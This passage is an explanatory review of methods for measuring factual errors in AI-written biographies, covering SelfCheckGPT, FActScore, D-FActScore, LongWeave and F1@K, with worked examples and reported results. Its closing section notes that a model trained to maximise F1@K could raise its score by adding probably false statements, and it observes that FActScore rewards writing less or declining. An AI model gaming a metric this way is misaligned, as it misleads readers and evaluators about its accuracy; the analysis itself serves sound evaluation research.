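- asking a language model whether the sample supports the sentence

In the last version, "yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average:

S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀) / 20

Suppose the main passage wrongly places Arve Furset's birth in Bergen. If three of the 20 samples also give Bergen and the others give different towns, the score is 17/20 = 0.85, and an evaluator would flag the sentence. If all 20 give Bergen, the score is 0 and the false sentence passes. A true sentence can also score higher than a false one. If each sample has a 30% chance of giving Bergen and an 18% chance of giving Askvoll, the correct birthplace, the expected score is 0.70 for the false sentence and 0.82 for the true one. A true detail that the other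 samples leave out gets a high score too, because they don't support it.

To compare detectors, the researchers sorted all sentences by score and moved the threshold for flagging from strict to lenient. At each threshold, precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong sentences that the detector flags. The first three columns below give the average precision over all levels of recall, in percent. For accurate sentences, the researchers reversed the detector's order.

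| Method | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding major inaccuracies, without the 32 wholly invented passages | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation with human scores for passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| SelfCheckGPT with contradiction model | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT with yes-or-no question | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 | 0.78 |
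| Yes-or-no question about the Wikipedia text | 93.6 | 65.3 | 73.1 | 0.86 |

The 93.4 is less impressive given that 73% of the sentences are inaccurate, so a random order already scores 73.0. The second column is a harder test, and there the best version of SelfCheckGPT reached only 53.2. In the last row, the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article replaces the 20 samples. This hardly changed the first column but added 12 points to the second, so a model's agreement with itself is a weaker check than a good source. SelfCheckGPT is most useful when no source is available. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation by only about 0.02.

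### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that such a method cannot detect. They had models answer trivia and science questions once without randomness and 15 times with it, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more, so a larger share of their errors were self-consistent.

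The researchers then tested semantic entropy, a detector that groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. Across four models and two datasets, it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 82 to 92% of the time for inconsistent errors, but only 36 to 54% of the time for self-consistent errors, which is about chance or worse. A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent one. Tan and colleagues improved a trained detector by adding internal signals from another model that read the answer.

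Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a broader re-test, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They applied 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors, including SelfCheckGPT, to answers from two small models, and reworded each question many times to see whether the model ever got it right. When the instructions allowed "I don't know", seven detectors based on uncertainty missed on average 50% of the confident errors that persisted under every rewording, compared with 36% of those that some rewording corrected. The persistent errors were only 4% of all errors in that condition, and results varied widely among the detectors. But the seven detectors gave their highest scores to responses in which the model openly expressed doubt, where readers have little need for a detector.

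### What a score on the GPT-3 passages measures

Researchers still use the 238 passages to compare detectors. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) describes them as the only dataset its writers knew of that was designed for methods based on several samples. In *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025), for example, Phi-3 scores 89.3 and Llama 3.1 8B scores 78.9 on finding inaccurate sentences in biographies that GPT-3 had written years earlier. Results like these are easy to misread. The labels apply only to GPT-3's sentences, so the scores don't show how accurately either model would write about the same people.

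The high share of inaccurate sentences also inflates detectors' F1 scores. *KEA Explain* (2025) lists an F1 score of 0.879 for SelfCheckGPT on this dataset. A program that flagged all 1,908 sentences as inaccurate would have a precision of 0.73, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.844.

Good results on GPT-3's errors may not carry over to other text either. *OpenHalDet* (2026) compared detectors across several tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers, SelfCheckGPT with the contradiction model scored 73.7 for general questions, 81.0 for mathematics and 52.6 for science. A simple measure based on how low a probability the model assigned to its own words did slightly better on the general questions, at 76.0, although the comparable measure had done clearly worse than SelfCheckGPT on the GPT-3 passages.

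An evaluator can give the 238 names to a new model and collect new passages. *aiXamine* (2025) does this, but its score depends on how well a model's statements agree with ten further responses from the same model. A model that always placed Furset's birth in Bergen would score well on that statement, whether or not it was correct. To measure the new passages' accuracy, someone has to compare them with a source and label them.

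### LongWeave's biographies from supplied facts

*LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) returned to the original task of writing from supplied facts, but with much longer texts. A program generates a network of relationships around a central person and extracts knowledge triples from it. The model has to include all of them in a fluent biography of about 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, with more triples for longer biographies. Because the program generates the facts, knowledge of real people is of little use to the model.

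The program also writes each triple as a plain sentence. A second model, Qwen2.5 72B, checks which of these sentences the biography reflects. The score measures completeness as the share of required facts that the biography contains. Since the checklist exists before the biography does, nobody has to extract statements from the finished text or search for sources. The scores below are averages over the four lengths, with 200 biographies for each.

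| Model | Required facts covered |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 47.2% |

All of these models are now old, so the figures are mainly useful as a baseline. The choice of judge made little difference to the biography scores. When six models judged Llama 3.1 8B's biographies, its score ranged only from 57.9% to 60.7%. On LongWeave's news-writing task, which also involves style, the same six judges' scores ranged from 10.4% to 28.9%.

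Xiao and colleagues also sorted the failures of one model, Qwen3 32B, across LongWeave's seven tasks. They counted 156 cases of missing facts, which were common in the biographies, and 27 of invented ones. A model given the facts thus seems more likely to omit one than to invent one. However, the biography score is better at detecting omissions. The task description mentions a penalty for invented information, but the score is the share of triples covered. A biography that included every triple and added a false marriage could still get full marks.

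### Faithfulness and accuracy from memory

A text is faithful if it agrees with the material the model was given, and accurate if it agrees with the world. The original WikiBio task and LongWeave test faithfulness, while GPT-3 had to write its passages from memory. A text can have either property without the other, as a supplied table about Furset shows.

| Birthplace in the supplied table | Model writes | Faithful to the table | True |
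|---|---|---|---|
| Askvoll | Askvoll | Yes | Yes |
| Askvoll | Bergen | No | No |
| Bergen, by mistake | Bergen | Yes | No |
| Bergen, by mistake | Askvoll | No | Yes |
| None | Askvoll | No | Yes |

Some tests create the third situation on purpose. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) includes one that replaces the right answer in a document with another name of the same kind. A model passes only if it repeats the false name, so knowing the right answer can lower its score.

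Hong and colleagues averaged results from several tests into one score for faithfulness and another for factuality, which mostly depends on what a model remembers. They compared models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions. For Mistral 7B, this training raised faithfulness from 38.6 to 43.3 and lowered factuality from 55.4 to 50.7. For one model based on Llama 2 7B, faithfulness fell by 0.8 points and factuality rose by 11.3. These are small models from 2023, and the faithfulness score includes ROUGE, which has the weaknesses of any overlap score. But the two scores moved in opposite directions for both models, which shows that neither can be used in place of the other.

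Whether to measure a model's faithfulness to a source or its own knowledge depends on how people use it. When a company generates biographies from its staff database, the model only has to reproduce the database, and the biographies can be only as accurate as the entries. If 99% of the entries are true and the model correctly reproduces 98% of those it uses, about 97% of the resulting statements are true, even for obscure people. When a user gives only a name, the model has no table to copy, so its accuracy depends on what it learned about that person in training.

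## Scoring a biography fact by fact

FActScore splits a biography into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each one against a chosen knowledge source. The biography's score, called factual precision, is the share of its atomic facts that the source supports. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 atomic facts per sentence, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

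### How the test works

Min and colleagues sampled 183 people from Wikidata who also had a Wikipedia page. They sorted candidates into five levels of popularity and four groups of countries, then drew evenly from the 20 combinations. They measured popularity by a person's mentions in Wikipedia or the page views of their article, whichever was larger. The lowest level covers people with fewer than 100 mentions and page views, and the highest covers people with at least 100,000 of either. Because the draw was even across levels, little-known people probably have much more weight in the average score than in users' requests.

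The researchers gave each model the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a person's name, and set aside responses in which the model declined to answer. InstructGPT split the remaining responses into atomic facts. Human annotators corrected its lists, splitting facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Freelance fact-checkers then searched English Wikipedia and gave each fact one of three labels. The examples come from a sentence about performer Ylona Garcia's television appearances.

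| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Wikipedia confirms the fact | She has appeared in *ASAP* |
| Not supported | Wikipedia contradicts the fact or has no evidence for it | She has appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* |
| Irrelevant | The fact has nothing to do with the person, or it elaborates on a fact that failed | *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show |

The sentence contains eight atomic facts, of which four are supported, two are not and two are irrelevant. Its factual precision is 4/8, or 50%. For a whole biography y, the formula is

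f(y) = supported atomic facts in y / all atomic facts in y

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals. Each biography counts equally, whatever its length, and the score does not measure completeness.

The definition assumes that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, that every fact matters equally, and that the source neither contradicts nor repeats itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they satisfy these assumptions reasonably well. Biographies mostly state specific facts rather than opinions, and Wikipedia covers many people fairly consistently.

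### The results from 2023

The researchers tested InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, a service that combines a language model with a search engine. All three versions are now outdated. The label shares below include declined requests and add up to about 100%. The last column is calculated from these shares.

| Model | Atomic facts per biography | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Declined | FActScore | Supported share without irrelevant facts |
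|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% | 85.4% |

Irrelevant facts lower the score because they count in the denominator. PerplexityAI's FActScore is 64.9 / (64.9 + 11.1 + 14.8) = 71.5%. Without the irrelevant facts, it would be 64.9 / (64.9 + 11.1) = 85.4%.

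Whether irrelevant facts should count depends on why they are irrelevant. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the request. In about a quarter of its biographies, at least one sentence was irrelevant regardless of what came before, compared with about 1% for the other two models. One request for a biography of John Estes produced a sentence about the actor William Estes. Such a sentence misleads the reader, so counting it is reasonable. But when a model wrongly adds a television show to someone's career and then explains that it is a television show, counting the second fact penalises the same mistake twice. The 71.5% covers the whole response, while the 85.4% covers only the statements worth checking.

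Two fact-checkers independently labelled a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI.

Scores were much lower for little-known people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% at the highest level of popularity to 16% at the lowest. PerplexityAI, which uses search, still lost about half of its score over the same range. Its citations did not indicate accuracy, since it cited a source for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

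### Replacing the fact-checkers with software

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic estimator. It works in four steps.

1. The software divides the biography into sentences, and InstructGPT splits each sentence into atomic facts, following worked examples in its prompt.
2. For each fact, a search program selects five passages from the person's own Wikipedia article.
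3. A second language model receives the passages, the fact and the question "True or False?" If its probabilities are available, the software takes the more likely of the two answers. Otherwise it reads the reply.
4. In some versions, another model hides each token of the fact in turn and estimates from Wikipedia text how likely that token is. The fact then counts as supported only if the average likelihood is high enough and the answer in step 3 was "True".

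The extra check in step 4 can correct for guesses based on names. One biography wrongly described the architect Samuel Oboh as Nigerian. The language model accepted this claim even when given passages, probably because of his name, but the token check rejected it because Wikipedia describes him as Canadian.

Min and colleagues report an error below 2%, meaning that the estimated average differs from the average from human labels by less than 2 percentage points.

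| Who or what judges the facts | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Small Llama model with passages and token check | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Neither estimator stays within two points for all three models. The reported figure comes from using the Llama version for InstructGPT and ChatGPT and a different version for PerplexityAI. Someone evaluating a new model without human labels can't know which version will be closer, so Min and colleagues recommend running both.

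A small error in the average also reveals little about individual facts, because opposite mistakes cancel out:

estimated number supported = true number + wrongly accepted − wrongly rejected

Random guessing misjudges half of all facts, yet its estimate of ChatGPT's average is off by only 8.3 points. The Llama version's estimate is off by only 0.4 points, but its F1 score for finding unsupported facts is 70.5%. F1 combines the share of its rejections that are correct with the share of unsupported facts that it rejects. About 41 of every 100 facts in ChatGPT's biographies lacked support, and the estimator rejected about 41, so an F1 score of 70.5% means that roughly 29 of those rejections were correct. The estimator wrongly rejected about 12 supported facts and wrongly accepted about 12 unsupported ones, so it misjudged nearly a quarter of all the facts.

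ChatGPT is better at judging individual facts, with an F1 score of 80.2% on the same biographies, but its average is 6.8 points too high because most of its mistakes are unsupported facts it accepted, which don't cancel out. An estimator that is good for comparing models may therefore be poor at finding the sentences that need correction.

Min and colleagues examined 30 of this judge's mistakes. In 70% of them, the selected passages contained no direct evidence for or against the fact. For example, a checker often has to read the whole article to establish that an actor was not in a certain film, but the estimator provides only five passages.

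### When a fact is unsupported but not false

A fact counts as supported if Wikipedia confirms it, which is not the same as being true. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts from PerplexityAI that the fact-checkers had labelled as not supported. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Finding | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicts the fact | 13 | Glover Teixeira became a US citizen in 2023 (Wikipedia gives 2020) |
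| The article as a whole speaks against it, often by not mentioning it | 7 | Kang Ji-hwan has donated to charities |
| The statement is subjective | 5 | Chadwick Boseman's achievements will prove heroic |
| The fact-checker made a mistake | 3 | Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of *Românul*, as the page about *Românul* confirms |
| The statement is irrelevant | 1 | Little information is available about Zamfir Arbore |
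| Wikipedia is inconsistent | 1 | The film *Kick* brought Sajid Nadiadwala several awards |

Fewer than half of these facts directly contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Absence from Wikipedia is stronger evidence against some kinds of facts than others. An actor's page usually lists the major films, so a missing film is fairly good evidence that the actor was not in it. But many people who give to charity have pages that don't mention it.

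The researchers also took 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people and searched the whole web for them. They found support for three, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that her Wikipedia page did not mention. With such a small sample, the share of unsupported facts with support online could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. If it is 10% and also applies to the least popular people, about 8% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies of them were true but unsupported, and its score of 16% for this group understates its accuracy by up to 8 points. That is a large correction, but accuracy would still be far below the 80% for the most popular people.

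Wikipedia's coverage also varies by country and language. Min and colleagues balanced their sample across groups of countries, but everyone in it needed a Wikipedia page, and the fact-checkers could use only the English edition. If a model correctly describes a concert by Arve Furset that only Norwegian newspapers covered, the fact counts as unsupported. Ignoring false statements in Wikipedia itself, the effect is

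score = share of facts that are true × share of those true facts that the source contains

Suppose a model writes biographies of an American actor and a Norwegian musician, and 80% of the facts in each are true. If English Wikipedia contains 95% of the true facts in the actor's biography and 60% of those in the musician's, checking against it gives scores of 76% and 48%. A comparison between countries could therefore show a gap even if the model is equally accurate about both. Checking against the web or several editions of Wikipedia would reduce this problem, but the web is more likely to contain sources that contradict each other.

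Supporting evidence can also be open to dispute. About 70% of the disagreements between fact-checkers involved a genuine question of judgment. For example, Gerhard Fischer's Wikipedia page has "inventor" in its title, but the metal detector he is known for existed decades before his patent. About 5% of the disagreements arose from inconsistencies within Wikipedia. Tim Fischer's time as Australian ambassador to the Holy See starts in 2009 on one page and in 2008 on another. Such cases violate the assumptions of the score, but the high agreement rates suggest they are uncommon in biographies.

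In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tests 29 models on his own biography. Because he can check their statements from memory, he avoids gaps in the source and can recognise a true statement that appears nowhere on the web. However, a test about one person can't show how accuracy varies with popularity or country, and nobody else can fully check his verdicts.

### How the splitting changes the score

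Two evaluators can give the same biography different scores because they split it into facts differently. The prompt that Min and colleagues gave InstructGPT includes the statement that in 1963 the astronaut Michael Collins became part of the third group selected by NASA. Their example splits it into five facts: that Collins became an astronaut, that he was one of the third group, that this group was selected, that NASA selected it, and that this happened in 1963. Each fact after the first repeats the previous one and adds a detail.

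Suppose a biography gets one detail of this statement wrong. The table compares the five overlapping facts with two separate ones: "Collins belonged to NASA's third group of astronauts" and "NASA selected Collins in 1963".

| Mistake in the biography | Score with five overlapping facts | Score with two separate facts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong year | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong group | 20% | 50% |

With the overlapping split, a mistake about the group counts four times and a mistake about the year counts once, even though the formula weights every fact equally. Human fact-checkers were told to judge only what each fact adds to the previous one, which avoids this effect, but the automatic estimator judges each fact separately and in full.

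The same example contains an error. The original sentence describes Collins as the back-up pilot for the Gemini 7 mission, but one of the atomic facts lists him as the pilot. A splitter that follows this example could turn a true sentence into a false atomic fact.

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured the effect of splitting. They used the same 500 biographies from each of 12 models and changed only the splitting method. To judge the methods, they introduced DecompScore, the average number of facts per biography that the original sentence supports. Four of their methods gave these averages:

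| Splitting method | Facts per biography | DecompScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredPatt, based on a grammatical analysis | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |
| Prompt from the WiCE dataset | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |
| Wanner and colleagues' own prompt | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| FActScore's original prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |

Most of the 11-point range comes from PredPatt, a poor splitter for this purpose. The original sentences did not support 14% of the facts it produced. For example, it turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil". Among the methods that simply prompt a language model, the average varied by only about two points. WiCE's prompt and Wanner and colleagues' prompt gave the same average, although one produced less than half as many facts as the other.

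Small differences can still change a ranking. The open model Alpaca 65B scored 3.3 points higher than InstructGPT with the original prompt, but 0.4 points lower with the WiCE prompt.

Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any fact that the original sentence does not support. With the original prompt, this raised the average FActScore from 35.3% to 38.0%, probably mainly by removing "facts" the software had extracted from refusals to write a biography, rather than by fixing bad splitting. ChatGPT, which declined about 16% of the requests, gained 7.7 points, while InstructGPT and the Alpaca models, which almost never declined, gained less than one point.

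DecompScore has a weakness of its own. As Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, points out, a splitter can raise it by restating the same fact in different words. Huang proposes three measures instead. Completeness is the probability, according to a trained classifier, that the facts together support the original text. Correctness is the share of facts that the original text supports. Semantic entropy measures how little the facts overlap. To calculate it, software puts two facts in the same cluster if one follows from the other, then computes

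semantic entropy = −sum over clusters of P(C) × log P(C)

where P(C) is the share of facts in cluster C. The five facts about Collins form a single cluster, because each follows from the next, so their semantic entropy is 0. The two separate facts form two clusters, which gives log 2, or about 0.69. A splitter needs high values on all three measures, since a list of unrelated inventions would also have high semantic entropy.

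Correctness is meant to catch a splitter that corrects errors in the text. Huang gives the example of a biography with a wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the splitter writes the right date instead, the checker confirms it, and the biography's error is counted as a correct fact. This is more likely when the splitter has more factual knowledge, so a stronger model does not necessarily make the score more reliable.

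Huang's classifier was 99% accurate on test data produced by the same automatic process as its training data, but only 83% and 72% accurate on two established collections of sentence pairs. It may therefore be less reliable on other kinds of text.

Other methods change which facts are scored. *DnDScore* (2024) describes VeriScore, which keeps only verifiable statements, and Core, which selects unique, informative facts. These would remove some of the subjective and repeated facts that distort FActScore, but the new scores couldn't be compared with the original ones.

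Even if a biography is split perfectly into facts, it is unclear whether they should all count equally. A biography with 29 true facts and a false criminal conviction has a factual precision of about 97%. By contrast, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes a tool that compares a text with a supplied document and flags the whole text if the evidence against any one claim is at least as strong as the evidence for it. That rule suits an editor who must approve or reject a biography. It would be less useful for comparing models, because a biography with one wrong date would get the same result as one that was wrong throughout.

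### An open version of the estimator

OpenAI has retired the version of InstructGPT that the original estimator used to split text into facts, so nobody can repeat the 2023 procedure exactly. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) replaced the closed models with open ones that anyone can download and keep. They first had four models judge the facts from the 2023 study and compared the models' scores with the human scores.

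| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Gemma | 48.8% | 60.0% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3% | 56.7% | 62.5% |
| Qwen | 42.8% | 49.7% | 52.6% |
| Olmo | 67.1% | 78.4% | 82.4% |

Gemma had the smallest total error, 12.2 points over the three models. Olmo accepted far too many facts, but its atomic facts closely resembled the human-corrected ones. Lage and Ostermann therefore chose Gemma for judging and Olmo for splitting, partly because Olmo's developers also publish its training data.

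They then scored biographies that ten models had written for Min and colleagues' larger automatic study. The table compares the results for four of these models with those from the two original estimators.

| Model | Original, judged by ChatGPT | Original, judged by Llama with token check | OpenFActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1% | 59.9% | 50.1% |
| ChatGPT | 71.6% | 60.4% | 46.5% |
| InstructGPT | 52.8% | 41.7% | 35.9% |
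| StableLM 7B | 17.3% | 16.3% | 9.2% |

Across the ten models, the new scores correlate above 0.99 with both sets of original scores. However, GPT-4's score for the same biographies varies by 23 points depending on the estimator. The correlation is high partly because the ten models differ so much in accuracy, so two similar models can still change order. The Llama estimator puts ChatGPT slightly ahead of GPT-4, while the other two put it behind.

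The lower scores may come partly from how the biographies are split into facts. Gemma was within two points of the human score when it judged human-corrected facts from ChatGPT's biographies, but when Olmo supplies the facts, OpenFActScore gives ChatGPT a score 14 points lower than the Llama estimator does. The two comparisons use biographies of different people, so this is only a suspicion. Having Gemma judge both Olmo's facts and the human-corrected facts from the same biographies would test it.

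### True statements about two different people

FActScore checks each fact separately, so it can miss errors in how a text combines them. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give the example of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football figure. An open Llama model wrote a single biography that combined the swimmer's birth in 1936 with the other man's death in 1970. The biography doesn't describe any one real person, but its FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every fact in it.

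To detect such cases, Chiang and Lee developed D-FActScore, which adds two steps. The evaluator first groups facts that a reader would take to be about the same individual. Each group is then matched to the person in Wikipedia who fits it best, and only that person's article can support its facts:

D-FActScore = facts supported by the article matched to their group / all facts

If a text openly describes two men named Hanley, its facts form two groups and can all count as supported. When the text merges the men, the facts form one group, and those about one of the men fail. A biography of John Hemming that combined the lives of three people scored 100% on FActScore but 71% on D-FActScore.

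Chiang and Lee selected 500 names that each belong to several people in Wikipedia. For each name, they gave each model five retrieved Wikipedia passages, which could be about different people with that name. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Separate lives described | People whose facts appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
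| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The last two columns are averages per text. ChatGPT usually distinguished the people, while Llama nearly always wrote a single biography, often combining facts about more than one person. Llama had a higher FActScore than Tulu because it copied sentences from the passages more faithfully, but its D-FActScore was lower because it was worse at distinguishing the people.

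These gaps apply to names chosen for their ambiguity. For an unusual name such as Arve Furset, the two scores should be nearly the same. The original estimator is also partly protected against the problem because it searches only one person's article. If the evaluator had specified the swimmer, that estimator should have rejected the other man's death date. But if a text clearly separated the two men, it would also reject correct facts about the other man, while D-FActScore would accept them.

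An automatic version of D-FActScore, which used GPT-3.5 to group the facts, ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did. Its scores were too high, by 8 points for Llama, so it still missed some cases where a biography combined facts about different people.

True facts about one person can also combine into a falsehood. Chiang and Lee illustrate this with a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the "because" is false, and this error lowers neither score. Min and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem and told their fact-checkers to read each fact in the context of its sentence. For example, if a text claimed that Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize while at the Sorbonne, "Marie Curie was at the Sorbonne" should count as supported only if she was there when she won. An automatic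 judge that receives the fact without its sentence can't apply this rule.

### More recent results

Companies still use FActScore's questions, but with different graders. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model lists the relevant claims in each biography. Another instance of o3 then checks them on the web, ten at a time, and marks each as true, false or unsure. OpenAI reports the share of claims that are wrong, so lower figures are better. The results appear in two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

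| Model | Wrong claims without search | Wrong claims with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.6% | – |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 6.9% | – |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |

GPT-5's 3.7% error rate does not correspond to a FActScore of 96.3%, because the original score penalises every fact that Wikipedia doesn't confirm, while o3 can search the whole web and mark a claim as unsure. This change of method probably makes a large difference, since GPT-4 scored 60 to 73% on the original estimators and GPT-4o, released the following year, is unlikely to have improved enough to explain an error rate of only 5.6%. Shorter biographies or more refusals could also lower the rate.

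The differences between models in the table are more informative because the same grader judged them all. With search off, o3 made more than six times as many false claims per 100 as GPT-5 with reasoning. When OpenAI compared a related grader with people on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the two agreed on 75% of the claims. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find real errors that people had missed. This is some evidence for the method, but biographies of obscure people may be harder to check than everyday conversations.

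xAI tested a model released in November 2025 on the 500 biography questions. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the model could search the web, and the company averaged the percentage of claims with major or minor errors in each biography. The technology news site VentureBeat reports this average as 2.97%, down from 9.89% for earlier versions, and calls it the model's score on FActScore. Under FActScore's original definition, a score of 2.97% would mean that Wikipedia supported almost nothing the model wrote.

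Grok's 2.97% is between the figures for GPT-5 and o3 with search, but the companies used different graders, so the figures don't establish a ranking. Neither company's figures measure how much biographies have improved since 2023. Min and colleagues have published the texts from their study, so someone could measure the improvement by scoring old and new biographies with the same splitter, judge and source.

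## Accuracy, completeness and length in biographies

FActScore measures factual precision but not completeness, which is the share of necessary facts that a biography includes. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can therefore score higher by writing less or by declining to describe people it knows little about.

Suppose one model writes a short biography of Arve Furset with 20 atomic facts, 18 of them supported, and another writes a long one with 60 facts, 48 of them supported. The short biography has higher precision, 90% against 80%. The long one has 30 more supported facts and 10 more unsupported ones.

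Gaps of this size occur between real models. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the share of requests a model answers and the number of facts per answer alongside the score, as they did in their 2023 study of biographies of 500 people. Multiplying the three figures gives a rough estimate of how many supported facts a request yields. The FActScores below use ChatGPT as the judge.

| Model | Requests answered | Facts per biography | FActScore | Supported facts per request (estimate) |
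|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.2% | 60.8 | 73.1% | 39 |
| ChatGPT | 84.2% | 37.0 | 71.6% | 22 |
| Alpaca 65B | 100.0% | 17.1 | 55.6% | 10 |
| Vicuna 13B | 76.6% | 50.9 | 46.6% | 18 |

GPT-4 and ChatGPT have similar precision, but GPT-4 provides far more information. Alpaca scores nine points higher than Vicuna. Per request, Vicuna produces nearly twice as many supported facts as Alpaca but also nearly three times as many unsupported ones (about 21 versus 8), so neither model is clearly better.

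Even the number of supported facts is only a rough guide to completeness, because some omissions matter more than others. Min and colleagues give the example of a precise biography of Mary I of England that covers her parents, her exclusion from the line of succession and her humiliation at being declared illegitimate, but not how she regained her place and became queen.

### The length penalty in FActScore's code

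The formula in the FActScore paper ignores length, but the released code does not. There, Min (2023) multiplies the precision of any biography with ten facts or fewer by

exp(1 − 10/n)

where n is the number of facts. The factor is 1 for ten facts, 0.78 for eight, 0.37 for five and 0.02 for two. A biography with five facts, all of them supported, therefore scores 37% instead of 100%. The two biographies of Furset both have more than ten facts, so they keep their scores of 90% and 80%.

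According to the documentation, ten facts correspond to roughly two sentences, and the penalty rarely changes the order of models unless one of them always writes very short responses. The penalty deters one-line biographies but gives no credit for detail beyond ten facts. The code applies the penalty by default and also returns the score without it, so readers comparing two FActScores need to know which version each evaluator published.

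The code checks for refusals only if the evaluator turns that option on. Otherwise, it may score a refusal as a biography. Its generic detector flags any response that begins with "I'm sorry" or contains "provide more", so it would discard a biography that says a politician promised to provide more housing.

### Credit for supported facts up to a target

LongFact, a set of questions from 2024, has a scoring rule that accounts for the amount of information in a response. GPT-4 wrote the questions, which cover 38 topics and call for answers of several paragraphs. LongFact's makers also built an automatic checker, SAFE. Like FActScore, it uses a language model to split the response into facts, but it then searches Google for each one, as *SAGE* (2025) describes. SAFE also rewrites vague references such as "he" and drops facts it considers irrelevant to the question. *FactAlign* (2024) uses a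 similar procedure but replaces Google with Wikipedia, which costs less and gives the researchers control over the source.

The scoring rule is called F1@K. If a response contains N facts, of which S are supported, then

precision P = S/N

completeness R = S/K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

K is the number of supported facts needed for full marks on completeness. When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (N + K). With K = 64, the short biography of Furset scores 36/84 = 0.43 and the long one scores 96/124 = 0.77. Other values of K give different results.

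| K | Short biography (18 of 20) | Long biography (48 of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 26 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 0.43 | 0.77 |

The short biography scores higher for K up to 20, and the long one scores higher from K = 21. The choice of K depends on how the biography will be used, not on anything in the two texts. Someone who needs two sentences for a concert programme would choose a small K, and an editor drafting an encyclopedia article would choose a large one.

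A large K also encourages guessing, just as the F-score does for short answers. If S is below K, adding a fact raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is above S / (N + K), which is half the current score. For the short biography with K = 64, that threshold is 21%. Under plain precision it would be 90%. A model trained to maximise F1@K could therefore raise its score by adding statements that are probably false.

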